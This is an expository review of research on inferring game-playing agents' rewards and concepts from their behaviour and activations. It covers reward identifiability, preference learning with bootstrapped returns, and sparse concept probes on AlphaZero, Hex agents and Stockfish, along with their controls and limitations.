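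Some rewards can't be recovered from an agent's choices, no matter how many environments it is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments containing something that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. In a maze whose lights go on and off on a timer, a mouse rewarded for both cheese and light would take the same routes as one rewarded only for cheese, because neither could affect the lights. Their value estimates could still differ, since the first mouse's would rise when more light was on the way.

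### Predicting choices in an untested environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's past behaviour can reveal about what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent acts as though it had a causal model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the training environment are correct, a condition they call *grounding*, and that the observer knows the agent's utility and has data on the outcomes of every decision.

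Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, $d_0$ and $d_1$. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of them do well on $d_1$, and half do well on $d_0$. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. $d_1$ seems to be the better choice, but nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the second drug had changed their blood pressure.

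Suppose the AI believes that all of that 60% would do well on $d_0$ and none on $d_1$. It would expect success rates of 80% for $d_0$ and 40% for $d_1$, and choose $d_0$. With the opposite beliefs, it would expect 20% and 100%, and choose $d_1$. Both sets of beliefs fit all the training data. The expected utility of $d_1$ minus that of $d_0$ could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

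The general condition for this kind of change compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for the other. If utility $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure and the new environment fixes some variable at $z$, the observer can rule out $d^*$ when the following is above zero for some other decision $d$:

$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) - P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}1) - \left(1 - P_{d^*}(z)\right)$$

The last term is the share of training cases in which the variable was not already at $z$. If 90% of patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the result for $d_1$ over $d_0$ would be $0.9 - 0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35$, and the observer could rule out $d_0$. The bound gets closer to −1 as the new condition becomes rarer in training. If the condition never occurred, as with a mouse that has never seen cheese outside the corner, the bound is −1 and the observer learns nothing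 from the data.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate results for the medical example under different assumptions or a different change in the environment. In each row of the table, the observer could rule out a treatment only if one of the numbers were above zero.

| Situation | Lowest possible advantage of $d_1$ over $d_0$ | Lowest possible advantage of $d_0$ over $d_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
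| The AI's beliefs are only roughly correct | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own proxy, which is at least 90% likely to indicate success when the observed utility does | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The observer knows only that 90% of the new patients have the relevant blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| The observer knows that something has changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The proxy row is most relevant to the maze, because a mouse may have learned to head for the corner rather than the cheese. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the reward, both bounds fall to −1. Data from several training environments can tighten them.

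These results limit what a researcher can learn by watching an agent in old environments. The researcher can still put the agent in the new one and see what it does, which is usually easy with a game. The uncertainty about beliefs also matters less for AlphaZero, since its search uses the actual rules to work out where each move leads, but the uncertainty about the value of the resulting positions remains.

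### Separating goals from beliefs

Someone whose only goal is to win at chess will often prefer a sequence of moves that captures a queen. If a program learning from that person's choices treated every preference as a sign of reward, it would conclude that queens are valuable in themselves. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use this example to argue that a short stretch of play needs a score with two parts:

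$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum is the reward received during the stretch, and $V(s_T)$ is the person's estimate of the reward still to come from its final state. Marklund and Van Roy call their total the *bootstrapped return*. For the chess player, capturing a queen adds nothing to the sum but raises $V$.

Leaving out $V$ can reverse the inferred order of rewards. Suppose one action earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state with value −1. The person prefers the first because its total is 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. Inferring rewards from enough choices like this without $V$ would wrongly assign the first action the higher reward.

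Scoring each stretch by its advantages instead can lead a program to infer the wrong reward when the person is mistaken about the environment. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so the person approves of moves to the left. If the program uses the real layout and models the person as knowing it too, it can explain this approval only by a large reward on the left. With the bootstrapped return, the program can represent the mistake in $V$ and still place the reward at the treasure.

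Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. First, a reward function must describe the person's preferences between complete futures. Second, the person must judge each stretch by imagining what would follow it, using one consistent, though possibly wrong, picture of how events unfold. In that picture, any stretch's effects on the future must be temporary. A single game of chess doesn't obviously meet this condition, because its result is permanent. If the assumptions hold, then whenever a reward function and a value function together reproduce all the person's preferences between stretches, the reward function matches the person's goals.

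They tested the method with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward from both, and needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the two stretches being compared ended in the same state, because the estimates of future reward then cancelled out. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a goal under those conditions, but it doesn't test whether real people choose this way.

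The method can distinguish Agent A from Agent B only if it compares stretches that start in different positions. Playing $a$ from the original position scores 0.9 for both agents ($0 + 0.9$ for A and $0.4 + 0.5$ for B). Agent A scores a winning stretch at 1 whether it starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$. Agent B scores it at 1 if it starts in $s_2$ but at 0.6 if it starts in $s_1$, because B loses 0.4 on leaving $s_1$. An agent in the middle of a game never has to compare stretches with different starting positions, because it can choose its next move but not the position it starts from.

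## Concept probes on AlphaZero's chess network

The choices of Agent A and Agent B could not show which of them was rewarded for winning a queen. With a real network, a researcher can also examine the activations between the input and the outputs. McGrath and colleagues, whose team included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this with AlphaZero in 2021 and published a revised account in 2022. They trained small models, called *concept probes*, to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. AlphaZero had learned from self-play alone, so it could not have copied these concepts from human games.

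### Concepts as functions of the position

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes the network's input and returns a number. One returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous scores. Any rule that a programmer can write down qualifies, so the researchers could test many concepts automatically. The method cannot test ideas that players use but nobody can turn into code, such as a position being easy to play.

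Ninety-three of the concepts come from Stockfish 8, released in 2016. Its handcrafted evaluation has terms for material, pawn structure, mobility, king safety, threats and space, among others, and a total that combines them. McGrath and colleagues chose this old version because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. A newer version would have suited them less because, as Sandmann and colleagues note, Stockfish 12 made a neural network its main evaluation in 2020, so its score no longer came mainly from human-written terms.

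The team wrote another 116 concepts themselves. Some describe patterns, such as a knight attacking two more valuable pieces at once, or a pawn that can't move without exposing its own king. One records whether a side can capture the opponent's queen. Another, the mate threat, is true when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Another is a simple measure of material using Shannon's piece weights. A few only loosely fit the definition of a concept, because they record whether the next move in the recorded game was a capture on a certain square, which depends on the player as well as the position.

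McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and used 100,000 positions to train the probes and 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left fewer positions for rare concepts (50,363 in the smallest training set). Because they used the same human games throughout, a change in a probe's accuracy could not come from AlphaZero reaching different kinds of positions as it improved.

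### The sparse linear probe

To build a probe, the researchers run the network on each training position and record one layer's 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If $\mathbf{z}_n$ contains the activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the value of the concept there, training looks for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that minimise:

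$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda\lvert b\rvert$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Such a probe is called *sparse* because it can use only a small part of the layer. For a yes-or-no concept, an extra function maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. The network's own parameters stay fixed.

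The probe is deliberately simple. A large neural network could learn to work out from the squares of the pieces whether a queen is in danger, and we would then learn little about AlphaZero from its success. The penalty also helps prevent overfitting, since a probe with 16,384 free weights could fit chance patterns in the training positions.

For concepts on a numerical scale, McGrath and colleagues score a probe on the test positions by:

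$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - \hat{c}_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\hat{c}_n$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At an $r^2$ of 0.75, the probe's squared error is a quarter of that of always predicting the average, so its typical error is half as large. If Stockfish's scores typically differed from their average by four pawns, the probe would typically be off by two. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and guessing gives 0.

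### What the controls can rule out

The network's input already contains all the information about a position, so layers cannot add any, but they can make a concept easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted photograph, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. A linear probe measures how easily a concept can be extracted from a given layer.

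As their first control, they therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If it does as well as the probe on the tenth layer, the first ten layers have not made the concept easier to extract. The 2022 version by McGrath and colleagues adds a comparison with the network before training, when its parameters are random. For most concepts, probes score low on both the raw input and the untrained network, so the higher scores after training must come from what the network learned.

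The other control replaces the concept with random numbers. McGrath and colleagues include it to check that the probe cannot separate any arbitrary set of positions, and they report scores of zero everywhere. This check is weaker than it sounds because each test position has its own random number, unrelated to anything in the training set, so no probe could predict it. A score well above zero would have exposed a fault in the testing procedure, such as test positions leaking into the training set, but without such a fault a score of zero was almost certain.

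The simple measure of material shows how much the raw-input scores depend on the penalty. The probe predicts each side's own material easily from the input, but it can predict the *difference* between the two sides only after AlphaZero has trained. A linear probe with no penalty could compute this difference exactly from the input, because it is a weighted sum of the pieces, with plus signs for one side and minus signs for the other. One likely reason the penalized probe fails is that both totals fall together as players exchange pieces, so a rough count of what is left on the board predicts either total fairly well but is little help in predicting which side is ahead. Training therefore gathered information already present in the input into activations that a sparse probe could use.

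### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept, at every layer, for a series of saved versions of the network from a run of one million training steps. They show each concept's results in a *what-when-where plot*, a surface with layer on one axis, training step on another, and the probe's score as its height.

The highest-level concept is Stockfish's total score. The probe does badly on it early in training, improves substantially after 16,000 steps, and passes an $r^2$ of 0.75 after ten layers in the network saved at 64,000 steps and in later ones. Improvement levels off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts begin to rise at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, their scores change with depth in several ways:

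| Concept | Probe's score in successive layers |
|---|---|
| Check, or a chance to capture the opponent's queen | Rises over the early layers |
| Mate threat | Rises throughout the network |
| Simple material difference | Rises with depth |
| Stockfish's terms for threats, material and imbalance | Peaks at an early layer, then falls sharply |
| Some concepts about pawns | Low, or close to zero, at every layer |

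(Stockfish's imbalance term compares the mix of pieces on each side and rewards, for instance, having two bishops against a bishop and a knight.)

A probe can predict mate threats from the network's activations. Because a mate threat depends on what the opponent could do next, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network calculates at least one move ahead without help from the search. For most concepts, the probes' scores stop rising after about the tenth layer. The last ten layers may be choosing moves or computing features the researchers didn't probe for. If so, the probes miss much of what happens just before the output.

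McGrath and colleagues suggest that probe accuracy for material falls in the later layers because the network uses the information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that material has stopped affecting the evaluation. AlphaZero's value head is small, so the network has to have most of its forecast ready by the twentieth layer. An early layer might encode a queen's advantage and a weak king separately, while a late one encodes mainly their combined effect. The trend also depends on the definition of material, since the simple piece count becomes easier to predict in the later layers while Stockfish's more elaborate material term becomes harder.

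A low score does not show that a concept is missing, either. If the network spreads a concept across thousands of activations, the penalty keeps the probe from using most of them. McGrath and colleagues suspect this partly explains why the probes do worse on Stockfish's general threats term than on specific threats, such as a queen capture. The penalty may affect pawn concepts more than most because the board usually has more pawns than other pieces. A low score can also mean that the network's version of a subjective idea, such as a serious threat, differs from Stockfish's.

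The rise at 32,000 steps coincides with a large gain in playing strength. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games of a match against the version from 16,000. Kramnik studied these games before seeing the other results, and judged that the earlier version understood material only crudely and the later one understood it well. AlphaZero's preferred opening moves also changed quickly between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. These observations make it less likely that the probes were detecting something unrelated to chess skill. But nearly everything about the network improves during this period, so the timing can't show that any single concept caused the better play.

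McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run of AlphaZero and got closely matching plots, so the pattern doesn't depend on one lucky run. Other researchers could not check the original results directly because the network's parameters were not released. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, instead probed twelve saved versions of an openly available Leela network with almost the same design as AlphaZero's. They tested eight concepts, including material advantage and threats to either queen, along with a set of random labels, and got results very similar to those for AlphaZero.

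### Twelve positions with a queen under attack

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors made by the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer of the fully trained network. They selected the test positions with the top 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

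McGrath and colleagues propose that the apparent difference in how AlphaZero and Stockfish value queens comes from how the two engines search. Suppose that material was equal until Black's queen captured White's, and that White can recapture on the next move. Counting the pieces now puts White nine points behind, but the recapture makes the sides level again.

Stockfish's evaluation function can return about −9 here without harm, because separate code extends the search until the exchange is over and the engine chooses its move using the score of about 0 at the end. AlphaZero has no such code. If its search reaches the position halfway through the exchange, it runs the network there and adds the resulting value to its averages, so a value based on the missing queen would distort those averages. Training therefore pushes the network to account for the coming recapture. A probe on the network's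 activations would then predict a score closer to 0 than to −9, which is an error in White's favour.

On this account, both engines could assign a queen exactly the same value and differ only in which part of the program handles the recapture. Any comparison of two engines' evaluations needs the same caution, because a gap between their scores for a position may disappear once each has finished its search.

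The evidence for the explanation is suggestive but not conclusive, and the 2022 version calls it a hypothesis. In its favour, McGrath and colleagues report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, and that they did not tune the cutoff. The outliers also lie close together in a two-dimensional plot of the layer's activations, so the network represents these positions similarly. However, they expect that most errors elsewhere are failures of the probe. The first version of the study reports that White could often take the queen without an exchange, while the second describes all 12 captures as part of an exchange. In both descriptions, Stockfish's score leaves out a capture that White can make immediately.

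The outliers also raise doubt about what the probe detects. In ordinary positions, a high Stockfish score and a likely win go together, so a probe trained to predict the score could succeed by using activations that track the likely result. In the middle of a queen exchange, the score doesn't match the likely result, and the probe's predictions seem closer to the likely result. The probe labelled "Stockfish's total score" may therefore be partly detecting AlphaZero's own forecast. Comparing the probe's errors with the value head's output in many such positions would be one way to check.

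### A probe for "good"

Of all the concepts on the list, Stockfish's total score comes closest to a general measure of how good a position is. An $r^2$ above 0.75 shows that a simple formula can extract most of the variation in this score from AlphaZero's activations. It does not directly show that AlphaZero evaluates positions much as Stockfish does.

A probe's $r^2$ does not indicate whether the agent pursues good positions or bad ones. Suppose a researcher defines *badness* as Stockfish's total score multiplied by −1. The best probe for badness has the same weights as the best probe for the total score, with their signs reversed. The errors and the penalty stay the same size, so $r^2$ is identical. The layer therefore encodes how bad a position is exactly as well as how good it is.

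The probes also predict accurately whether the opponent is threatening checkmate, but nobody would infer from this that AlphaZero treats being checkmated as desirable. People reject that inference because they know how AlphaZero was rewarded and have seen it defend against such threats, rather than because of the probe's accuracy.

A probe of this kind can succeed on a network that doesn't choose moves. A network that only forecasts the results of recorded games would have to represent material, king safety and threats to forecast well, and a probe might extract Stockfish's score from its layers just as accurately. This network never acts, so it makes no choices that could be steered towards anything.

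*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies several kinds of probe to a different chess network. It starts from the principle that if a model truly understands a concept, some direction in its activations should separate positions with the concept from positions without it. Even if that is right, finding such a direction does not show that the model understands the concept, because the positions with the concept could share some other feature that explains the separation. Understanding a concept is also different from valuing it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes probes for 172 concepts in Maia-2, a chess network that can be set to different skill levels, and more modestly calls what they measure "knowledge encoding".

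A probe also does not show whether a high Stockfish score raises AlphaZero's own forecast. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 version of their paper that predicting a concept accurately does not determine how it relates to the network's outputs. To study that relation, they separately fitted the value head's output to a set of concepts. Sandmann and colleagues similarly distinguish the *representations* that probes test for from the *preferences* that show in the moves a network favours.

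### Concepts that go together

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. This limitation matters most when two concepts usually occur together, because a probe for one may be detecting the other.

For example, suppose a researcher tests whether a layer encodes being a queen ahead, using equal numbers of positions with and without the extra queen. The side with the extra queen is winning in 95% of the first group, and the corresponding side is winning in 30% of the second. A probe that detected only who was winning would be right in 95% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its accuracy would be 82.5%, for a score of 0.65. The researcher could easily mistake this for good evidence that the layer encodes the extra queen.

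Neither control would reveal the mistake. Random numbers aren't correlated with anything, so a probe trained to predict them can't succeed by detecting a correlated concept. Probing the raw input fails because who is winning is hard to extract from the input but becomes easier to extract from the network's activations as it trains. The plot for the extra queen could therefore show the same rise with training and depth as the plot for a concept that the network encodes separately.

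Researchers can rarely solve this problem by comparing positions that differ in only one concept, because changing one concept in a chess position usually changes others. For example, a pinned queen can't leave its line without exposing its own king. To release it, a researcher has to move the queen, the king or the attacking piece, or put something between them. Each of these changes also affects which squares the pieces control, how safe the king is, or which captures are possible. Stockfish's evaluation penalises some pins on the queen, so the total score changes as well. If AlphaZero's activations or its choice of move then changed, the researcher would not know which difference was responsible.

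McGrath and colleagues say the best available solution is a model that generates new inputs with a chosen value for one concept, so that a researcher can vary the concept deliberately instead of relying on existing positions. The generated positions would still have to follow the rules of chess, so no model could produce one in which a queen is pinned but all its moves remain legal and safe.

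## Whether an encoded concept guides play

A probe may find the bishop pair in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it to evaluate positions. To learn whether a concept affects play, researchers have to compare the probe's accuracy with what the agent does. In Hex, they built positions where the agent loses unless it plays a move that uses the concept. In chess, they retrained Stockfish without examples of a concept and measured how much weaker it became. They also used AlphaZero's search to look for concepts that nobody had defined in advance.

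### Bridges in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a game can't end in a draw.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied AlphaZero-style agents that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex on a nine-by-nine board. Their main agent has eight layers and, as Black, wins about 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

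The concepts are patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the *bridge*, two pieces of the same colour that don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner fills the other to connect the pieces. Seven of the nine concepts concern connections like this or ways of holding off an attack along an edge. The other two describe empty cells that aren't worth filling.

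For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. Some contained the pattern, and in the others they moved its pieces to random cells. They trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of board apart. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and trained a second set of probes. A scrambled board contains the same information, but its bridges no longer mean anything in Hex. The score, called *selectivity*, is the accuracy on the real boards minus the accuracy on the scrambled ones. This control is stricter than the random numbers that McGrath and colleagues used with AlphaZero, because a probe can do fairly well on scrambled boards if the pattern is easy to detect.

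Selectivity was high for patterns already connected to the edges of the board and slightly lower for patterns standing alone. To test whether the agent could also use the concepts, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions for each one. In a bridge test, Black's bridge is the last link in a chain from top to bottom, and White's pieces reach up to it from both sides. White plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells. Black wins by filling the other, but any other move lets White break through and win. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connection concepts to win.

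Across 21 saved versions of the agent, results on the behavioural tests began to improve about halfway through training, and the agent learned to use the bridge about 60% of the way through. The correct move had started to stand out from the alternatives earlier, but not enough for the agent to choose it. The network's design doesn't include information about which cells are neighbours, so Lovering and colleagues checked whether it spent this early period learning that, but it learned the layout of the board at about the same time as the concepts.

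Search passed the tests before the policy head did, and test results began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search seems to discover the concepts, and that the network acquires them as its policy head learns to predict the moves search selects. So for a time, the agent used bridges without encoding them in a form the probes could detect.

Lookahead probably explains this. If Black fails to defend the bridge, a search of the next few moves will reach White's completed chain, which is a loss for Black under the rules. The search can therefore find the saving move without any concept of a bridge. The policy head chooses without looking ahead, so its later success is better evidence that the network recognises the pattern.

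Even the policy head might be recognising something broader. In every test position the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that had learned only to block such chains could pass the tests. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the agent's results differed somewhat from concept to concept. They also didn't test whether the agent plays the wrong move on the same boards where the network fails to encode the pattern. Encoding and use both level off near the end of training, but as with AlphaZero's chess network, the timing can't show that one causes the other.

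The probes also found concepts that the behavioural tests don't cover. The final layers best encode patterns that can win the game at once, while the middle layers best encode patterns that stand alone and may matter later. Networks with two and four layers do the same. Since every behavioural test connects the pattern to the edges, passing them doesn't show that the agent uses the long-term patterns in its middle layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that probes of a chess network detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but less in deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. Accuracy also fell significantly on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so some of the probes' success seems to have depended on familiar openings.

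Other researchers extended probing to more agents in 2022. Pálsson and Björnsson's *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* summarises a study by Tomlin and colleagues, who trained linear probes to predict Go terms, taken from move-by-move commentary, from a Go network. The later layers represented these terms best, but the earlier layers were better for simple patterns of stones. Another group tracked which concepts chess agents learned on small boards, in an environment fast enough for researchers without large computing resources. These studies suggest that the AlphaZero results weren't limited to one network, but probes on Go and small-board networks have the same limits as probes on AlphaZero.

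### Concepts missing from Stockfish's training

Stockfish is a good engine for testing probes because researchers can compare its neural network's score for a position with the score from its older, handwritten evaluation function. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) made this comparison in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* and found that the network emphasises dynamic features, such as threats, and evaluates king safety differently from the handwritten function.

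In a 2024 study, Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much individual concepts contribute to Stockfish's strength. They trained the network of Stockfish 15.1 on a large set of positions generated by Leela, then trained six more versions, each without the positions that contained a particular concept. To hide the bishop pair, for example, they removed all positions in which only one side had two bishops. Each altered engine played 9,000 games against the regular one, and they used the number of Elo points it lost to measure the concept's importance.

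| Hidden concept | Altered engine's score against the regular engine | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

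Pálsson and Björnsson invented the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and the loss of 1.8 points is small enough to be due to chance. The rest of the order largely matches the advice in chess books, where a pair of bishops is worth much more than a pair of knights.

They then trained probes to predict each concept from the second layer of the regular network. The accuracy of linear probes correlated with importance at 0.69, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.68 for decision-tree probes and 0.73 for small neural networks. Pálsson (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, calls probe results and importance "only moderately correlated". For example, the probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, but hiding the bishop pair lowered the engine's Elo rating by more than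 twice as much as hiding the knight pair.

Six concepts are also too few to measure such a correlation precisely. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results don't reliably show that probe accuracy is correlated with importance.

Pálsson and Björnsson got better results from the same probes when they also probed each altered network for the concept it had never seen in training, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy for the regular network. The difference correlated with importance at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. For the queen and the bishop pair, accuracy fell noticeably when the network had not trained on the concept, while for the less important concepts it stayed about the same. This suggests that probes can often detect a concept in a network that never had to learn it. The method requires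 retraining the network for every concept, which often takes too much compute. Subtracting the accuracy for an untrained network takes much less, but it did not improve the correlation over plain accuracy.

The study also found that linear probes can miss information that a network has kept. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. The reconstructions became almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have encoded whether White had a queen. But as training continued, a linear probe on those numbers became less accurate at detecting the queen. The accuracy of a probe made from a small neural network followed the improvement in reconstruction more closely. The fall in probe accuracy for material in AlphaZero's later layers could have a similar cause.

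To see how the missing positions had changed the engines, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a simple formula, with one weight for each kind of piece, to each network's evaluations. The engine that had never seen a bishop pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, while the one that had never seen a knight pair advantage overvalued the second knight. The regular engine had apparently learned from positions with two knights to value the second one less. A probe's accuracy would not show that the two pairs affect the evaluation in opposite ways.

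The drop in Elo is also an imperfect measure of importance. The engine trained without positions where only one side has a queen still valued the queen only about half a pawn less than usual. It must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions, so the loss of 31.6 points measures what the removed positions added to its play rather than how much it relies on queens altogether. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that removing positions can also remove other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

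This experiment measures a concept's importance by its contribution to winning, so the bishop pair's high score is expected if Stockfish values it only because it predicts good results. If an engine pursued a feature at the expense of winning, training it without that feature might make it stronger. Leaving out any one of the six concepts did not have that effect.

### Concepts taken from AlphaZero's search

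The Hex and Stockfish studies began with concepts that people already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that people might not have. They used AlphaZero's search to find ideas behind whole plans.

From a given position, search produces a preferred line of play and many lines that it rejects because they have lower values or fewer visits. Schut and colleagues run the network on each position in a preferred line and in a rejected one, and record the activations of one layer. If $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ contains the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ those at the same step of the rejected line, they look for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves:

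$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\ \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The vector gives each activation a weight, and most of the weights are zero, as in a sparse probe. The weighted sum must be at least as high along the preferred line as along the rejected one at every step up to $T$. If one activation is consistently higher in the preferred line, for example, it may be the only one that needs a nonzero weight. The all-zero vector meets every condition, so a usable version also has to exclude it.

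Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues add rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They skip pairs with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between those lines may have been arbitrary. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

The search for new concepts focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. It also focused on two layers, including one in the policy head, where activations varied in more independent ways across positions from AlphaZero's games than across positions from human games. In layer 19, for example, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while those from the same number of positions from grandmaster games spanned 7,857.

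Schut and colleagues then filtered the vectors by whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected positions where it separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an early version of AlphaZero whose first choice matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only vectors that could be reconstructed more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. About 17 in 1,000 vectors passed both filters.

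In the teaching experiment, the vector is used only to select the examples. The student learns from AlphaZero's moves in them and never receives the vector. The examples for a concept also improved the student's play in randomly chosen positions more than random examples did, so they may have been more instructive in general, as well as teaching a particular idea.

Four grandmasters, all former or current world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

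| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But if each concept counts as one observation, the mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than the reported error suggests. Schut and colleagues, who describe the study as a proof of concept, note that the grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than for particular concepts.

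In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In the line that follows, White gives up a queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black has made the pawn move, and lost otherwise. AlphaZero therefore doesn't always try to keep its queen. It may still value queens for their own sake, because an agent that valued both queens and winning would also make the sacrifice if it improved the chance of winning enough.

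Schut and colleagues assume that all of AlphaZero's plans have the same "terminal goal", the best possible result. They treat aims such as winning a piece or controlling more of the board as "instrumental goals", which serve that result in particular positions. Their method does not test this assumption. Search sorts the lines into preferred and rejected largely by their predicted results, so a vector that only tracked AlphaZero's forecast would usually have a higher value along the preferred line. It would meet the conditions without representing any separate idea about chess. A vector that represents something more specific, such as an exposed king, could also meet them because that feature predicts success.

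Separating preference from predicted success requires an engine that sometimes prefers a line with a lower chance of winning. KataGo does this because its search also counts points. If a vector were higher in the lines KataGo chose for their larger margins, despite a slightly lower chance of winning, it would have to track something other than the chance of winning. AlphaZero's search produces few such cases because its values already combine everything its training rewarded.

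### When the win is already safe

The forced positions in Hex have a similar limitation, because defending the bridge and winning require the same move. An agent that valued bridges for their own sake would pass the tests as well as one that valued only winning. Lovering and colleagues chose forced positions because the agent often passed up a quick win when a slower one was as safe. It was not rewarded in training for winning sooner, whereas MoHex's programmers wrote code that makes it connect the winning chain.

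In one of their examples, Black can win at once by filling a certain cell, but in most of 100 searches the agent gave a higher probability to a move that forms a new bridge and wins a turn later. This is more likely to show indifference to the length of the game than a preference for bridges. Both moves win, so their values are almost equal and search has little basis for choosing the faster one. In another won position, the agent sometimes played a move with no real effect on the game, and it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Indifference also explains this, but a preference for bridges would not.

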